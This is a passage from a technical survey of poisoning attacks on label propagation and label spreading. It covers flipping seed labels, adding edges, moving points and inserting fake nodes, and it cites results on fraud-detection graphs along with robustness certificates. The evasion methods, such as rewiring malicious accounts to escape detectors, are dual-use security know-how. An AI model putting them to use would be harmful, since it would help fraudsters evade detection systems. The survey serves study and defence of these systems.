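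Liu and colleagues write that they subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its variance, though they may have meant the standard deviation, which is the usual choice. If they did divide by the variance, the result depends on the original units. A pixel with values from 0 to 255 and a standard deviation of 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.01 after the division. If all 780 pixels were like this, two random images would have a squared distance of about 0.16, and at γ = 0.6 their edge would have weight 0.91. Nearly every pair of images would then have a weight close to 1, the weight for identical images. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same procedure would put two random images so far apart that their edge weight would round to zero.

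For the other experiment, Franci gives the file format of the images but no scaling.

#### Iteration limits and stopping rules

Liu and colleagues attacked the exact harmonic solution, while Franci and colleagues attacked scikit-learn's implementation, which repeats the averaging step until the values barely change. With a narrow kernel, the two can give completely different predictions.

In the code by Woolam and Upadhyay, each point also has an edge of weight 1 to itself. On the first pass, the unlabelled points have no values yet, so each one takes the average label of the seeds, weighted by its edges to them, which is exactly the direct-influence vote. On later passes, each point takes a weighted average of its own current value, which has weight 1, and its neighbours' values, so its value hardly changes if the neighbours' weights are tiny.

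Suppose an unlabelled point has almost no direct weight to any seed, but the little it has favours a negative one. Its only close neighbour is an unlabelled point whose value is fixed near +1, and the edge between them has weight 0.01. In the harmonic solution, the point is clearly positive because the neighbour outweighs the distant seeds. In the code, the first pass sets the point to −1, and each later pass moves it about 1% of the remaining way towards +1. It is still at about −0.5 after 30 passes and turns positive only after about 70.

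The limit on the number of passes matters in such a case. Franci and colleagues state a limit of 30, the default in an older release of scikit-learn. But Franci lists version 0.23.2 among the requirements, and in that version *sklearn.semi_supervised.LabelPropagation* has a default of 1,000. It is unclear which limit applied in the experiments.

For a much narrower kernel, neither limit matters. The code stops once the changes in a pass, summed over all points and classes, fall below 0.001. With 12,357 unlabelled images, this happens on the second pass if each image's edges to all others have a total weight below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. At γ = 20, the edge to a neighbour at a squared distance of 0.85 has a weight about that small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images that differ by 0.1 in each of 100 pixels are further apart than that, so nearly all pairs of handwritten digits would be too.

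In that case the learner returned only the direct-influence vote. MIR would then be close to an exact count of what each flip does, which could explain why it agreed so well with the measured falls in accuracy. This is an inference from the code and the default settings, and it would be wrong if the features had been scaled to lie much closer together.

γ can also be too large. At γ = 20, weights round to zero beyond a squared distance of about 37. If any image had no seed within that distance, the code would divide zero by zero on the first pass. The next pass would spread the undefined value to every unlabelled image, and the code would then assign them all to the same class. Error would be near 50% with or without an attack. This did not happen in the run in question, which had an error rate of 3%, but anyone who repeats the experiment should check for it.

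#### Global or local influence

One hypothesis is that influence is global in one experiment and local in the other. In the local case, each image's label depends on the few seeds nearest to it, so the attacker has to flip seeds in each neighbourhood to cause errors there. The MIR figures look like the local case, with about 60 wrong images per flip at the smallest budget and about 40 at the largest, where there are on average 19 images per seed. In the global case, nearly all nodes share one value, close to the degree-weighted label mean.

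The global half of this hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a clean accuracy of 98%. If 1,000 seeds have equal influence everywhere, five flips move the shared value by only 0.01, so they can reverse half the predictions only if nearly all the margins in one class are smaller than 0.01. But the average of 1,000 labels drawn at random from two equally common classes typically differs from 0 by about 0.03. The shared value would usually be on the wrong side of the threshold for one class before any attack, so accuracy that high would require an unusually lucky draw.

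A few seeds with very high degrees could overcome this, because flipping them would move the shared value much further. But then flipping the highest-degree seeds should have done serious damage, and Liu and colleagues found that it did far less damage than greedy search. Their degree attack was weaker than it needed to be, but their result still casts some doubt on the explanation.

It is also possible that the exact formula is more responsible than the graph. With a very narrow kernel, a random walk moves back and forth within a tight group of points until it leaves along the group's strongest outgoing edge, however weak that edge is. It may pass through many such groups before it reaches a seed, so a single seed can determine the predictions for thousands of images that are nowhere near it. The exact formula includes all of these walks, but scikit-learn would stop long before they had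 any effect. On the same graph, the exact formula could therefore be fragile while scikit-learn is fairly robust. Whether five seeds could control half of mnist17 this way depends on the shape of the data, and nobody seems to have checked.

None of this explains the flat 3% from greedy search. If influence is local and each image depends on one seed, the damage from several flips is the sum of the damage from each. Greedy search is then the best possible attack and should do at least as well as MIR, which reached 16% with the same number of flips. Even random flips should give about 5% errors at the smallest budget and 20% at the largest. The greedy solver in this comparison most likely used different predictions from those of the learner it attacked. For example, it might have used the exact formula with a γ so large that rounding errors made K inaccurate. This is a guess, but it is enough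 reason not to treat the 3% as evidence that greedy search is weak or that label propagation on MNIST is safe.

The doubled image count is also unexplained. If every image appears twice, each identical pair would act almost like a single node, and the duplication alone wouldn't make five seeds so powerful.

Running both attacks on both set-ups would settle most of these questions, especially if someone also published the column sums of K and the errors in each class. Until then, the 50% and 16% figures are each best read as a result for one graph and one piece of software.

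### Who could change a seed label?

In 2019, two reviewers of the paper by Liu and colleagues raised a more practical objection. One asked why it mattered that these methods could be poisoned, and whether security-sensitive applications still used them. The other found the problem important but complained that the paper gave no real scenario in which it would arise.

Franci and colleagues mention that poisoning occurs in crowdsourcing. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues report a real case of someone altering seed labels to attack a working system based on label propagation, whether in crowdsourcing, fraud detection or fake-account detection.

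Unlabelled data may deserve more attention than seed labels. Carlini (2021) points out that unlabelled data get strictly less review than labelled data, since avoiding that work is the reason for using them, so an attacker can slip in harmful examples more easily. In Carlini's experiments, making 0.1% of the dataset malicious was enough to make the trained model misclassify chosen inputs. If a project has only 50 seeds, an expert could check all of them with little effort.

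Crowdsourcing gives an attacker access to labels but limits the choice of seeds. Suppose that an attacker controls 10% of the workers, that the platform assigns images at random, and that one worker labels each image. The attacker then labels about 100 of 1,000 seeds. This is far more than five, but the chance that the batch includes all five of the most damaging seeds is about 1 in 100,000, so the attacker can only choose the best flips within the batch. If three workers label each image and the majority decides, the attacker controls the outcome for only about 28 seeds. With 50 seeds in total, the attacker controls between one and two on average.

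How much the restriction helps depends on the graph. If influence is spread evenly, nearly any seeds of the right class will work, and 28 flips are plenty. If a few seeds hold most of the influence, the attacker will probably miss them.

The attacker also needs to know which seeds matter. Both attacks assume access to all the features, but crowd workers see only the images they label. The assumption is realistic when the dataset is public and less so inside a company. A fraudster might influence labels through false reports, or by running accounts that behave well until a moderator confirms them as honest. But to calculate K or MIR for a payment network, the fraudster would need to see the links between other people's accounts, which the operator normally keeps private.

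## Is label spreading harder to attack than label propagation?

Scikit-learn's documentation for *LabelPropagation* recommends label spreading as "more robust to noise". Noise usually means random mistakes, whereas an attacker picks the mistakes that do the most harm. Label spreading also offers some protection against chosen mistakes, but less than it first seems to.

### A limit on how far the output can move

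Label spreading multiplies the starting labels Y by the matrix

M = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹

so M plays the part that K plays in label propagation. It also has a random-walk meaning. A walker starts at node i and, at every node it visits, stops with probability 1 − α. If all nodes have the same degree, M_ij is the chance that the walker stops at j. (Otherwise, multiply this chance by √(d_i/d_j).) Unlike the walker in label propagation, this one can pass through seeds, and it can stop at an unlabelled node, where it collects no label at all.

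Zhou and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of S lie between −1 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ of S gives M an eigenvalue (1 − α)/(1 − αλ), which is at most 1. Since M is symmetric, it can't multiply a vector's length by more than its largest eigenvalue, so an attacker who changes the labels by some Euclidean distance changes the output by at most that distance. K has no such limit, and at a label rate of 0.23% its largest singular value is at least about 21. On the six-node graph at α = 0.5, the part of M that links seeds to unlabelled nodes has a largest singular value of 0.28, compared with 1.08 for K.

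However, the outputs also shrink. On a graph with equal degrees, every row and column of M sums to 1, so the absolute values of the outputs add up to at most the number of seeds. Their average is therefore at most the label rate, which is 0.001 with 50 seeds among 50,000 nodes. In regression, a user would have to scale such outputs up to get sensible numbers, and the limit on the attacker would grow by the same factor.

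Only the sign matters in classification, and Zhou and colleagues point out that dropping the factor 1 − α leaves the predictions unchanged. But dropping it raises the limit from 1 to 1/(1 − α), which is 100 at α = 0.99. Because the limit depends on an arbitrary scale, we can't use it to judge how easily the signs change.

We can still turn it into a count of reversed predictions. Flipping k labels changes Y by a length of 2√k, so it can reverse at most 4k/m² nodes with a margin of at least m. For two flips and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 800 nodes, which would be a useful guarantee on a graph of 50,000 nodes. For a margin of 0.001, the limit is 8 million nodes, which is more than that graph contains.

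Learning theory gives another reason for caution. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, call an algorithm stable if replacing one labelled point with another changes no output by more than some amount β. A small β means the error on the labelled points is a good guide to the error elsewhere. They find that label spreading and label propagation may both be unstable in general, although added constraints can give stable versions. In label spreading, a labelled point's own label always has a weight of at least 1 − α in its output, so β doesn't shrink as the number of labelled points grows. But their analysis concerns regression and the choice of labelled points, so it doesn't settle which algorithm better withstands flipped labels.

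### When can neighbours correct a false seed?

Soft clamping lets a seed's neighbours override its label, but only when α is large. On the example graph, this happens to seed b at α = 0.99, and b's output turns positive only when α is above about 0.93. On a graph with equal degrees, the weights on the seed labels in each node's output sum to at most 1, and a seed's own label gets at least 1 − α, so the other seeds cannot override it if α is 1/2 or less.

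Correcting a false seed's label also requires enough other seeds. Suppose that a fraction r of the other nodes are seeds, placed at random. On average, they have at most αr of the weight at the false seed. Even if all their labels are correct, they need more than 1 − α to override the false label, so r must be above (1 − α)/α, which is just over 1% at α = 0.99. Many of the settings in which label propagation is most fragile have far fewer labels than that, so a typical false seed there will keep its false label.

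When label spreading corrects a false seed, it can also correct other nodes. If a region has no seeds of its own and connects to the rest of the graph only through one false seed, label propagation gives the whole region the false label. In label spreading, walks continue past the seed and the region takes the sign of the seed's output, so if the rest of the graph corrects the seed, it also corrects the region.

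Flipping seed j's label still changes the output at every other node i by −2M_ij y_j, whether or not j's own output ends up correct.

### The same flips on the six-node graph

The example graph shows how little the size of the outputs matters. At α = 0.5, label spreading gives these values:

| Labels | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.259 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| a flipped | −0.259 | −0.056 | −0.014 |
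| b flipped | 0.278 | 0.134 | 0.379 |
| c flipped | 0.239 | −0.023 | −0.352 |

Flipping a's label moves the three values by a total length of 0.53, compared with 1.97 in label propagation, but still reverses all three signs. The signs reverse for every α between 0 and 1 because seeds b and c have the same degree and share u3 as their only neighbour. Their opposite labels therefore cancel at all three unlabelled nodes, and a's label alone determines the signs.

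Flipping c does more harm in label spreading than in label propagation. In label propagation, it reversed u3 and left u2 exactly on the threshold, because b and c together had as much weight at u2 as a. In label spreading, they have √2 times as much weight as a, again for every α, so u2 turns negative as well. Degree normalisation causes this by reducing the weight of a, which has twice the degree of b or c. Above α ≈ 0.967, flipping c also reverses u1.

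Attaching 1,000 unlabelled nodes to u1 doesn't help the victim either. Label spreading gives each seed a fixed total influence: if we multiply each entry M_ij in column j by √d_i and add the results, we always get √d_j. Unlike in label propagation, a therefore gains no influence from the new nodes, and its existing influence is spread more thinly over them. The new nodes receive no influence from elsewhere that could outweigh u1's, so each has the same sign as u1, and flipping a reverses 1,003 predictions, just as in label propagation.

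This example shows that a smaller response to label changes isn't enough to make the predictions safer. It can't show which algorithm is usually safer, because it is only one tiny graph with exact ties.

### What α does to the attacker's options

The walker in label spreading takes α/(1 − α) steps on average before it stops, which is 99 steps at α = 0.99, one at α = 0.5 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.2. As α nears 1, the walk on a connected graph becomes so long that its starting point no longer matters, and M_ij approaches √(d_i d_j) divided by the total degree of the graph. Every output then has the sign of

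Σ √d_j y_j

with the sum over the seeds. This is a single vote for the whole graph, much like the degree-weighted label mean in label propagation at low label rates.

Avrachenkov, Gonçalves and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Optimization Framework for Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, derive this limit for a family of methods with a parameter σ. Near α = 1, these methods assign every node to the class whose seeds have the largest sum of d_j^σ. Label spreading has σ = 1/2, a softly clamped relative of label propagation has σ = 1, and a method based on PageRank has σ = 0. In a test on a random graph with two classes of 100 nodes and one seed in each, the seeds had degrees 28 and 31. Near α = 1, every method except the PageRank one assigned all 200 nodes to the class with the degree-31 seed, even though the other class was more densely connected.

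The exponent changes which seeds are worth flipping. Near α = 1, flipping a seed with nine times the usual degree counts as much as nine ordinary flips when σ = 1, but only as much as three in label spreading. High-degree seeds are therefore less attractive targets in label spreading. But correctly labelled ones also do less to counteract false labels, which is why flipping c could do so much damage in the example.

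With σ = 0 every seed has equal weight, so an attacker gains nothing from choosing high-degree seeds. Avrachenkov and colleagues call the PageRank method more robust, but they mean robust to the choice of α and of which points to label. When each class has the same number of seeds, the classes have equal total weight and local differences decide the predictions. If an attacker flips two of 25 positive labels, 23 positive seeds remain against 27 negative ones, and near α = 1 all nodes become negative. Avrachenkov and colleagues also consider normalising each class's labels. If the victim divides them by the number of seeds in the class, the totals are equal again after any attack that leaves seeds in both classes.

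All these methods give the same result when every node has the same degree. *Semi-supervised Learning with Regularized Laplacian* (2015) achieves this on any graph by replacing the weight matrix W with I − τL, where τ is a positive number. Every row of the new matrix sums to 1, so the degrees are all equal.

Whether α = 0.99 is close enough to 1 for this global vote depends on the graph. In the earlier example of 10 seeds among 70,000 points, a walk in label propagation ended about 84 neighbour distances from its start, while a walk of 99 steps ends only about 10 away. Label spreading could therefore keep influence local on a graph where label propagation gives nearly every node the same value, which would help it resist an attacker who can make only a few flips.

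The evidence is mixed. Calder and colleagues write that variants of label propagation with soft constraints perform similarly poorly at low label rates. This makes sense for variants that loosen only the constraint on the seed labels, because their walks still continue until they reach a label. It is less clear why it should apply to label spreading, whose walks can stop without reaching one. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on 3,874 images of the digits 1 to 4, with between 4 and 50 labels and α = 0.99, label spreading made fewer errors than both nearest-neighbour classification and label propagation with class mass normalisation. A method that put nearly all images in one class could not have done that, but the labels were all correct, so these tests don't measure resistance to attack.

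As α nears 0, the seeds the fewest edges from a point decide its prediction, and more distant seeds matter only where the nearer ones cancel out. On a graph that joins every pair of points, each prediction is a direct vote of the seeds, with seed j's edge weight to the point divided by √d_j. When α is this small, an attacker has to flip labels in every neighbourhood where they want errors.

### The settings in scikit-learn

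scikit-learn's *LabelSpreading* defines α in the same way as Zhou and colleagues, as the share that comes from a point's neighbours, but the default is 0.2, near the opposite end of the range from their 0.99. The other defaults are γ = 20 and at most 30 passes.

Scikit-learn's user guide, *Semi-supervised learning*, describes the hard clamping of label propagation as α = 0. This is true of the seeds, but setting α = 0 in label spreading would stop the labels from spreading rather than produce label propagation, and the code rejects that value.

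At the default α of 0.2, 80% of walks stop where they start, 16% stop after one step, 3.2% stop after two, and fewer than 1% go further, so thirty passes are more than enough. When all nodes have equal degree, this α also prevents other nodes from overriding a seed's label, so a user who chooses label spreading to correct false labels doesn't get that benefit from the default settings.

The limit on passes starts to matter when the user raises α. At 0.99, only 26% of walks stop within the first 30 steps. After 30 passes, the code in effect stops the other 74% wherever they are and warns that the values have not converged. When Zhou and colleagues ran label spreading on two interlocking half-moons with one label each, they showed its progress over 400 passes, and the two shapes were clear in the last one. A run that ends after 30 passes may not spread correct labels far enough. It also keeps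 false labels from travelling more than 30 edges, so an attacker who uses the exact matrix M would overestimate their reach. The attacker can easily correct for this, because the output after 30 passes is still linear in the labels.

If no label reaches a node, scikit-learn's *_label_propagation.py* gives the node a score of zero for every class and then assigns it the first class. On a sparse graph or with a very narrow kernel, this could look like a successful attack that pushes nodes toward the first class.

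### How the ranking attack fared

Franci and colleagues tested their attack on both algorithms in 2022. They first checked how well a seed's major influence range (MIR), which counts the nodes whose direct vote that seed decides, predicts the damage from flipping its label. Their measure was Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges cover label rates of 5%, 15% and 25%:

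| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | rcv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | 0.95–0.96 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Label spreading | 0.59–0.63 | 0.30–0.35 | 0.42–0.43 |

On MNIST at a label rate of 5%, ignoring ties, MIR puts about 98% of pairs of seeds in the right order for label propagation and about 81% for label spreading. Franci and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm makes only a slight difference to resilience. But these results are correlations, which measure how well MIR ranks the seeds, not how much harm the flips do. MIR could rank the seeds perfectly for an algorithm on which every flip is harmless. To calculate the correlations, Franci and colleagues had to flip each seed label in turn and record the error rate for both algorithms. They could have compared the algorithms directly using the average and largest error rates, but they published only the correlations.

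Much of the drop on MNIST may come from the software. With a very narrow kernel, the edges from each point to itself may keep scikit-learn's label propagation at the result of the direct vote. The code for label spreading removes these edges and rescales the rest by degree. If two unlabelled points are each other's closest neighbours, the edge between them then has a weight near 1 in S, however small its kernel weight was. Labels can pass along such edges even at a small α, and MIR leaves out everything that arrives this way. If this is right, the omission explains the lower correlation, which is then only weak evidence of how fragile label spreading is.

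To measure the damage, Franci and colleagues next flipped between 5% and 20% of the seed labels in order of MIR, with 25% of the points labelled, and trained random forests and small neural networks on the output of each algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the error of these classifiers rose about twice as steeply with label propagation as with label spreading. It also rose more steeply with label propagation on MNIST and rcv1. On MNIST, flipping 20% of the seed labels raised the random forest's error by 16 percentage points after label spreading and by 33.3 points, from 0.4% to 33.7%, after label propagation.

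The exact size of the gap is uncertain. For neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 after label propagation, the paper's text gives an increase of 45% at the largest budget, but the table for the same setting shows the error rising from 16.5% to 40.5%. The settings are also unclear, because Franci and colleagues say they used scikit-learn's defaults but give a clamping factor α of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Either value is at the local end of the range, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable label spreading is at α = 0.99.

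More importantly, MIR ranks the seeds less accurately for label spreading, so the attack flips some labels that do little harm. The 16 points on MNIST are fewer than the roughly 20 that random flips would cause if all seeds had equal influence. The random forest may have smoothed away some of the errors, but MIR's choices may also have been little better than chance. Franci and colleagues didn't report results for random flips or the error rates of label spreading's own output. The experiment shows that label spreading withstands an attack designed for label propagation better than label propagation does. An attack designed for label spreading might do much more damage.

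### An attack designed for label spreading

There seems to be no published attack of this kind. Liu and colleagues mainly attack label propagation and extend their work to manifold regularisation. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison by Franci and colleagues.

Such an attack would be easy to build, because an attacker who knows α can replace K with M and run the same greedy search or search over flip probabilities. Because M has no negative entries, sorting the seeds by M_ij still gives the smallest successful attack on a single target node, and the same count still certifies the prediction.

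An attacker who doesn't know α would face a new difficulty, since the best targets can depend on it. On the six-node graph, flipping only node c's label reverses two predictions at the default α and all three at 0.99. An attacker who assumed the wrong value would miscount the damage, though node a would be a good target here at either setting.

A fair test would run greedy search with K against label propagation and with M against label spreading, on the same graph with the same seeds, for values of α from 0.2 to 0.99. It would also have to report accuracy without an attack, because the α at which false labels do the least damage may also give lower accuracy when all the labels are correct.

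## What can an attacker do by changing the graph instead of the labels?

An attacker who changes the graph changes the matrix K (or M in label spreading) that multiplies the labels. All the attacks so far left this matrix fixed and changed the labels. Changing the matrix can reverse predictions while every seed keeps its correct label, so checking the labels would not detect the attack.

### The effect of one new edge

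Let G be the inverse (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹, so that K = G W_ul. This is a different matrix from the G of Poisson learning. In the circuit picture, column j of G holds the voltages at the unlabelled nodes when one unit of current enters at node j and every seed is at 0 volts. All entries of G are nonnegative, and G_jj is the resistance between j and the seeds.

Suppose the attacker adds an edge of weight w from seed s to unlabelled node j. The new edge carries a current of w(y_s − f'_j) into j, where f' is the new solution. The voltages respond in proportion, so

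f' − f = w(y_s − f'_j) × (column j of G)

The unknown f'_j is still on the right. Reading this equation at node j itself gives y_s − f'_j = (y_s − f_j)/(1 + wG_jj), and therefore

f' = f + [w(y_s − f_j) / (1 + wG_jj)] × (column j of G)

For an edge between two unlabelled nodes i and j, the same steps give

f' = f − [w(f_i − f_j) / (1 + wR_ij)] × (column i of G − column j of G)

with R_ij = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij. To delete or weaken an edge, use a negative w. An edge between two seeds has no effect at all, because hard clamping fixes both ends.

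For the six-node graph, G is 1/12 times the matrix with rows (5, 3, 1), (3, 9, 3) and (1, 3, 5). Let the attacker join b, whose label is −1, to u2 with an edge of weight 1. The value at u2 is 1/2 and G_22 is 3/4, so the factor in front of column 2 is (−3/2)/(7/4) = −6/7. Column 2 is (1/4, 3/4, 1/4), and the solution changes from (5/6, 1/2, 1/6) to

(13/21, −1/7, −1/21)

Two of the three nodes change class, and all the labels are still correct.

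### Where should the edge go?

Both formulas contain the difference between the values at the edge's two ends, so an edge between nodes with equal values changes nothing. The most damaging edges usually join nodes with opposite predictions, or a seed of one class and an unlabelled node deep inside the other class, because the difference is largest there.

Adding an edge from a seed moves each prediction towards that seed's label or leaves it unchanged. Adding an edge between two unlabelled nodes brings their values closer without making them cross, so neither node changes class if both values had the same sign. A third node can still change class if its margin is small and it depends on the node whose value falls.

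The size of the difference isn't the whole story, because column j matters too. These are the results of extra edges from b:

| Extra edge from b | Difference in value | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| To u1, weight 1 | 1.83 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| To u2, weight 1 | 1.50 | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| To u3, weight 1 (doubling the old edge) | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.29 | −0.18 |
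| To u1, weight 3 | 1.83 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

At weight 1, the edge to u1 spans the largest difference but reverses no predictions, because a's edge to u1 has weight 2. Once the new edge weighs more than 2, it reverses all three predictions. The edge to u2 can't reverse all three at any weight, because even an infinite weight only turns u2 into a second negative seed and leaves u1 at 1/3.

That limit holds on any graph. As w grows, the edge's effect approaches that of fixing node j's label at y_s, so adding an edge from a seed is a partial version of adding a false seed label at j. A light edge is enough where G_jj is large, which happens in regions with only weak links to any seed. These are the same kind of regions that were easy to control by flipping one label.

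The attacker can compute G once and use it to score every possible single edge. But the effects of several edges don't simply add up, as those of label flips do. On their own, weight-1 edges from b to u1 and u2 lower the value at u2 by 0.32 and 0.64. Together they lower it by 0.81 rather than 0.96, because each edge changes the G that determines the effect of the other. Sorting edges by their individual effects therefore doesn't find the smallest attack on a single node, whereas sorting label flips does.

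At very low label rates, nearly all nodes share the degree-weighted label mean m. Adding an edge to a seed raises the seed's degree and therefore its share of m. In the earlier case of 25 seeds per class, flipping two positive labels moved m from 0 to −0.08. If each seed has degree 10, producing the same shift with edges alone takes roughly 50 new edges of weight 1 from negative seeds to ordinary nodes. That is many more than two changes, but only about one edge in 7,000 if the graph has 70,000 nodes with ten neighbours each.

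### Moving the data points

On a kernel graph, the attacker changes edges by moving data points, and Liu and colleagues allow only the seeds to move. Moving seed s changes its edges to all unlabelled points but not the edges between unlabelled points. For small moves, the total shift in the predictions is the sum of the shifts from each edge. The edge to point j contributes its change in weight times (y_s − f_j), times column j of G.

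The Gaussian kernel magnifies the effect of these moves. Moving a seed from distance r to distance r − t from a point multiplies the weight of the edge between them by exp(γ(2rt − t²)). At γ = 1, a move from distance 2 to distance 1.5 makes the edge almost six times as heavy.

In the earlier example, an unlabelled point had one seed at distance 1 and ten at distance 2, and the near seed had 67% of the weight at γ = 1. If the near seed is positive and the other ten are negative, the prediction is positive. An attacker can reverse it by moving the positive seed out to just over 1.3, or by moving a single negative seed in from 2 to about 1.26. On a graph that links only nearest neighbours, a small move can also add or remove a whole edge, which a gradient-based search would not account for.

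A plain gradient attack would move every seed a little, which is unrealistic if the attacker controls only a few records. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues add a group lasso penalty equal to λ times the total distance the seeds move. Because the penalty uses the distance and not its square, it reduces small moves to exactly zero. They use proximal gradient descent, which alternates an ordinary gradient step with a step that shortens every seed's move by a fixed amount and cancels any move shorter than that. A larger λ leaves fewer seeds changed. Because the weights depend nonlinearly on the features, the method may stop at a local optimum.

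A 2019 paper tested this attack on mnist17, the images of 1s and 7s. The only result it reports is a plot of the moves, ranked by length. The plot gives an idea of how much the attack concentrates on a few seeds, but the paper gives no error rate, so we can't compare moving images with flipping their labels. It is also unclear which error the attack maximised, because the example is introduced as regression but mnist17 is a classification dataset.

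### Adding nodes

An attacker who can't change existing edges may still be able to add nodes. An unlabelled node with one edge has no effect on the rest of the graph, as we saw with the 1,000 dead ends attached to u1. If it has two edges, with weights p and q, it is equivalent to a single edge of weight pq/(p + q) between its neighbours, because resistances in series add.

On the six-node graph, a new node with edges of weight 2 to b and to u2 has the same effect as the weight-1 edge above. The old nodes again end up at (13/21, −1/7, −1/21). Two new nodes, each with edges of weight 1 to b and to u2, also have this effect.

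On a kernel graph, the attacker can get a similar effect by submitting unlabelled points that lie between two clusters. At γ = 1, two points at distance 3 share an edge of weight 0.0001. A point halfway between them has an edge of weight 0.105 to each, which gives a path of weight 0.053, more than 400 times the direct edge. This calculation ignores the new point's edges to all other points. The attacker doesn't need access to any label or existing record. Carlini's warning that unlabelled data get less review than labelled data applies here.

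### Tests on security graphs

The largest experiments come from fraud and spam detection, where some of the people in the graph have a reason to alter it. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked linearised belief propagation, a close relative of label propagation. Each node starts with a score of θ if it is a known malicious account, −θ if it is a known normal one, and 0 otherwise. The final scores p satisfy

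p_i = (starting score of i) + w × (sum of p_j over the neighbours of i)

with the same weight w on every edge, and a node with a negative final score counts as normal. Like label spreading, the method doesn't clamp the seeds. Unlike label propagation, it sums the neighbours' scores instead of averaging them.

The attacker controls some malicious accounts and wants the detector to miss them. Wang and Gong minimise the cost of the changed edges plus a multiple of those accounts' scores. They treat each possible change as a number between 0 and 1, alternate between updating the scores and updating the changes, then round each change to 0 or 1. The gradient pushes towards adding an edge to account v if its score p_v is negative, and towards deleting one if p_v is positive. This is close to the rule for label propagation, with the neighbour's score in place of the difference.

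With 100 connected target accounts and at most 20 changed edges per account, the detector missed these shares of the targets:

| Graph | Average degree | No attack | Random changes | Simple rule | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 0% | 2% | 43% | 94% |
| Enron email | 11 | 0% | 3% | 76% | 100% |
| Epinions | 21 | 0% | 2% | 63% | 99% |
| Twitter | 25 | 0% | 2% | 43% | 88% |

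The simple rule deletes a target's edges to other malicious accounts and uses any remaining changes to add edges to random normal ones. It works quite well, so an attacker can do much of the damage without optimisation. Nearly all the changes in the optimised attack were added edges, including all 2,000 on Enron. Wang and Gong suggest this is because a sparse graph has far more missing edges than existing ones.

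These attacks make large changes to a node's links. An Enron address with the average 11 links, for example, ends up with 31. The malicious accounts in the Twitter data were real suspended users. For the other datasets, Wang and Gong made the malicious side of the graph by copying the normal side and joining the two with 10,000 random edges.

The results in the table are also based on every edge being equally hard to change, although a fraudster can't easily make a stranger accept a link. When Wang and Gong set the difficulty at 1 for an edge between malicious accounts, 10 for one to a hacked account and 100 for one to any other normal account, the detector still missed between 60% and 92% of the targets.

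The attacker didn't need exact knowledge either. On Epinions, an attack planned with w = 0.5 still hid 88% of the targets from a detector that used w = 0.01, and an attacker who could map only 20% of the normal accounts did nearly as well as one who had the whole graph. The same edge changes also worked against other methods. A detector based on random walks, which is closer to label propagation, missed 3% of the Facebook targets before the attack and 92% after it.

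*Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections* (Xu, Du and Zeng, 2020) obtained similar results by adding fake nodes and optimising only those nodes' edges. In the best cases for the attacker, all the fake nodes and all the targets escaped detection.

Neither study attacked the harmonic solution itself. The formulas above leave little doubt that changing edges can alter it, but how many edges an attacker would have to change on a real graph has yet to be measured.

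### Proving that no edge change can matter

A robustness certificate for edge changes has to cover every graph the attacker could produce. If the attacker controls 100 possible edges, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such graphs. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) show how to cover them all without checking each one, and describe their result as the first certificate of any kind for label propagation.

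It applies to methods whose output is ΠH, where

Π = (1 − α)(I − αD⁻¹A)⁻¹

and A is the matrix of edges, all of weight 1. Row t of Π is the personalised PageRank of node t. It gives the share of time that a walker spends at each node if at every step they follow a random edge with probability α and otherwise jump back to t. H holds one row of class scores per node. For label propagation these are the seed labels, with zeros for unlabelled nodes.

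This is the softly clamped variant with D⁻¹A, so the certificate as stated covers neither the harmonic solution nor label spreading. Label spreading also divides each seed's label by the square root of the seed's degree. The certificate should therefore apply to label spreading as long as the attacker can't change the seeds' degrees, though Bojchevski and Günnemann don't discuss that case.

#### The attacker's choices as a decision process

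Since the prediction at t is a linear function of the walker's visits, we can treat each visit to a node as earning a fixed reward. The attacker wants to maximize the walker's total reward for the wrong class. At every node, the attacker chooses which of the edges under their control the walker may use. This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which the outcome of each choice depends only on the current state, which here is the walker's current node.

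If the attacker has only a local budget, a limit b_v on the changed edges that leave each node v, an exact solution is quick to find:

1. Start with any permitted set of changes and compute the value x_i of every node i, which is the expected reward that a walker collects from there before jumping back.
2. At each node, compare the value of every possible neighbour with the average over the current neighbours. Adding an edge helps the attacker if the value is above the average, and deleting one helps if it is below.
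3. At each node, keep the most helpful changes, up to the local budget. Repeat until the set stays the same.

The attacker's best set of changes doesn't depend on the target t, so running the algorithm once for each ordered pair of classes gives the worst-case margin of every node. No permitted attack can change a node's prediction if this margin is positive, but if it is negative, the algorithm has found an attack that does.

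The same reasoning should work for hard clamping, where a walk ends at the first seed it reaches and collects that seed's label. Suppose the attacker may add one edge of weight 1 at each unlabelled node of the six-node graph. No node has a lower value than seed b, so the worst attack links all three unlabelled nodes to b (doubling the edge from u3). The values at u1, u2 and u3 become 0.15, −0.40 and −0.35, so only the prediction at u1 is certified against every attack of this kind.

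A global budget, which limits the total number of changes, makes the problem much harder, because each change at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem is at least as hard as finding the k new links that raise a web page's PageRank the most, for which no efficient exact method is known. They use linear programming to solve a relaxed version, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound still proves that the attacker can't change the prediction, but a negative bound doesn't show whether the attacker can.

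The certificate treats edges as directed. Changing an undirected edge counts as two directed changes, so the guarantee also holds for undirected graphs if the budgets allow for both. The attacks it finds may not work on undirected graphs, since they can change an edge in only one direction.

#### How many nodes are safe?

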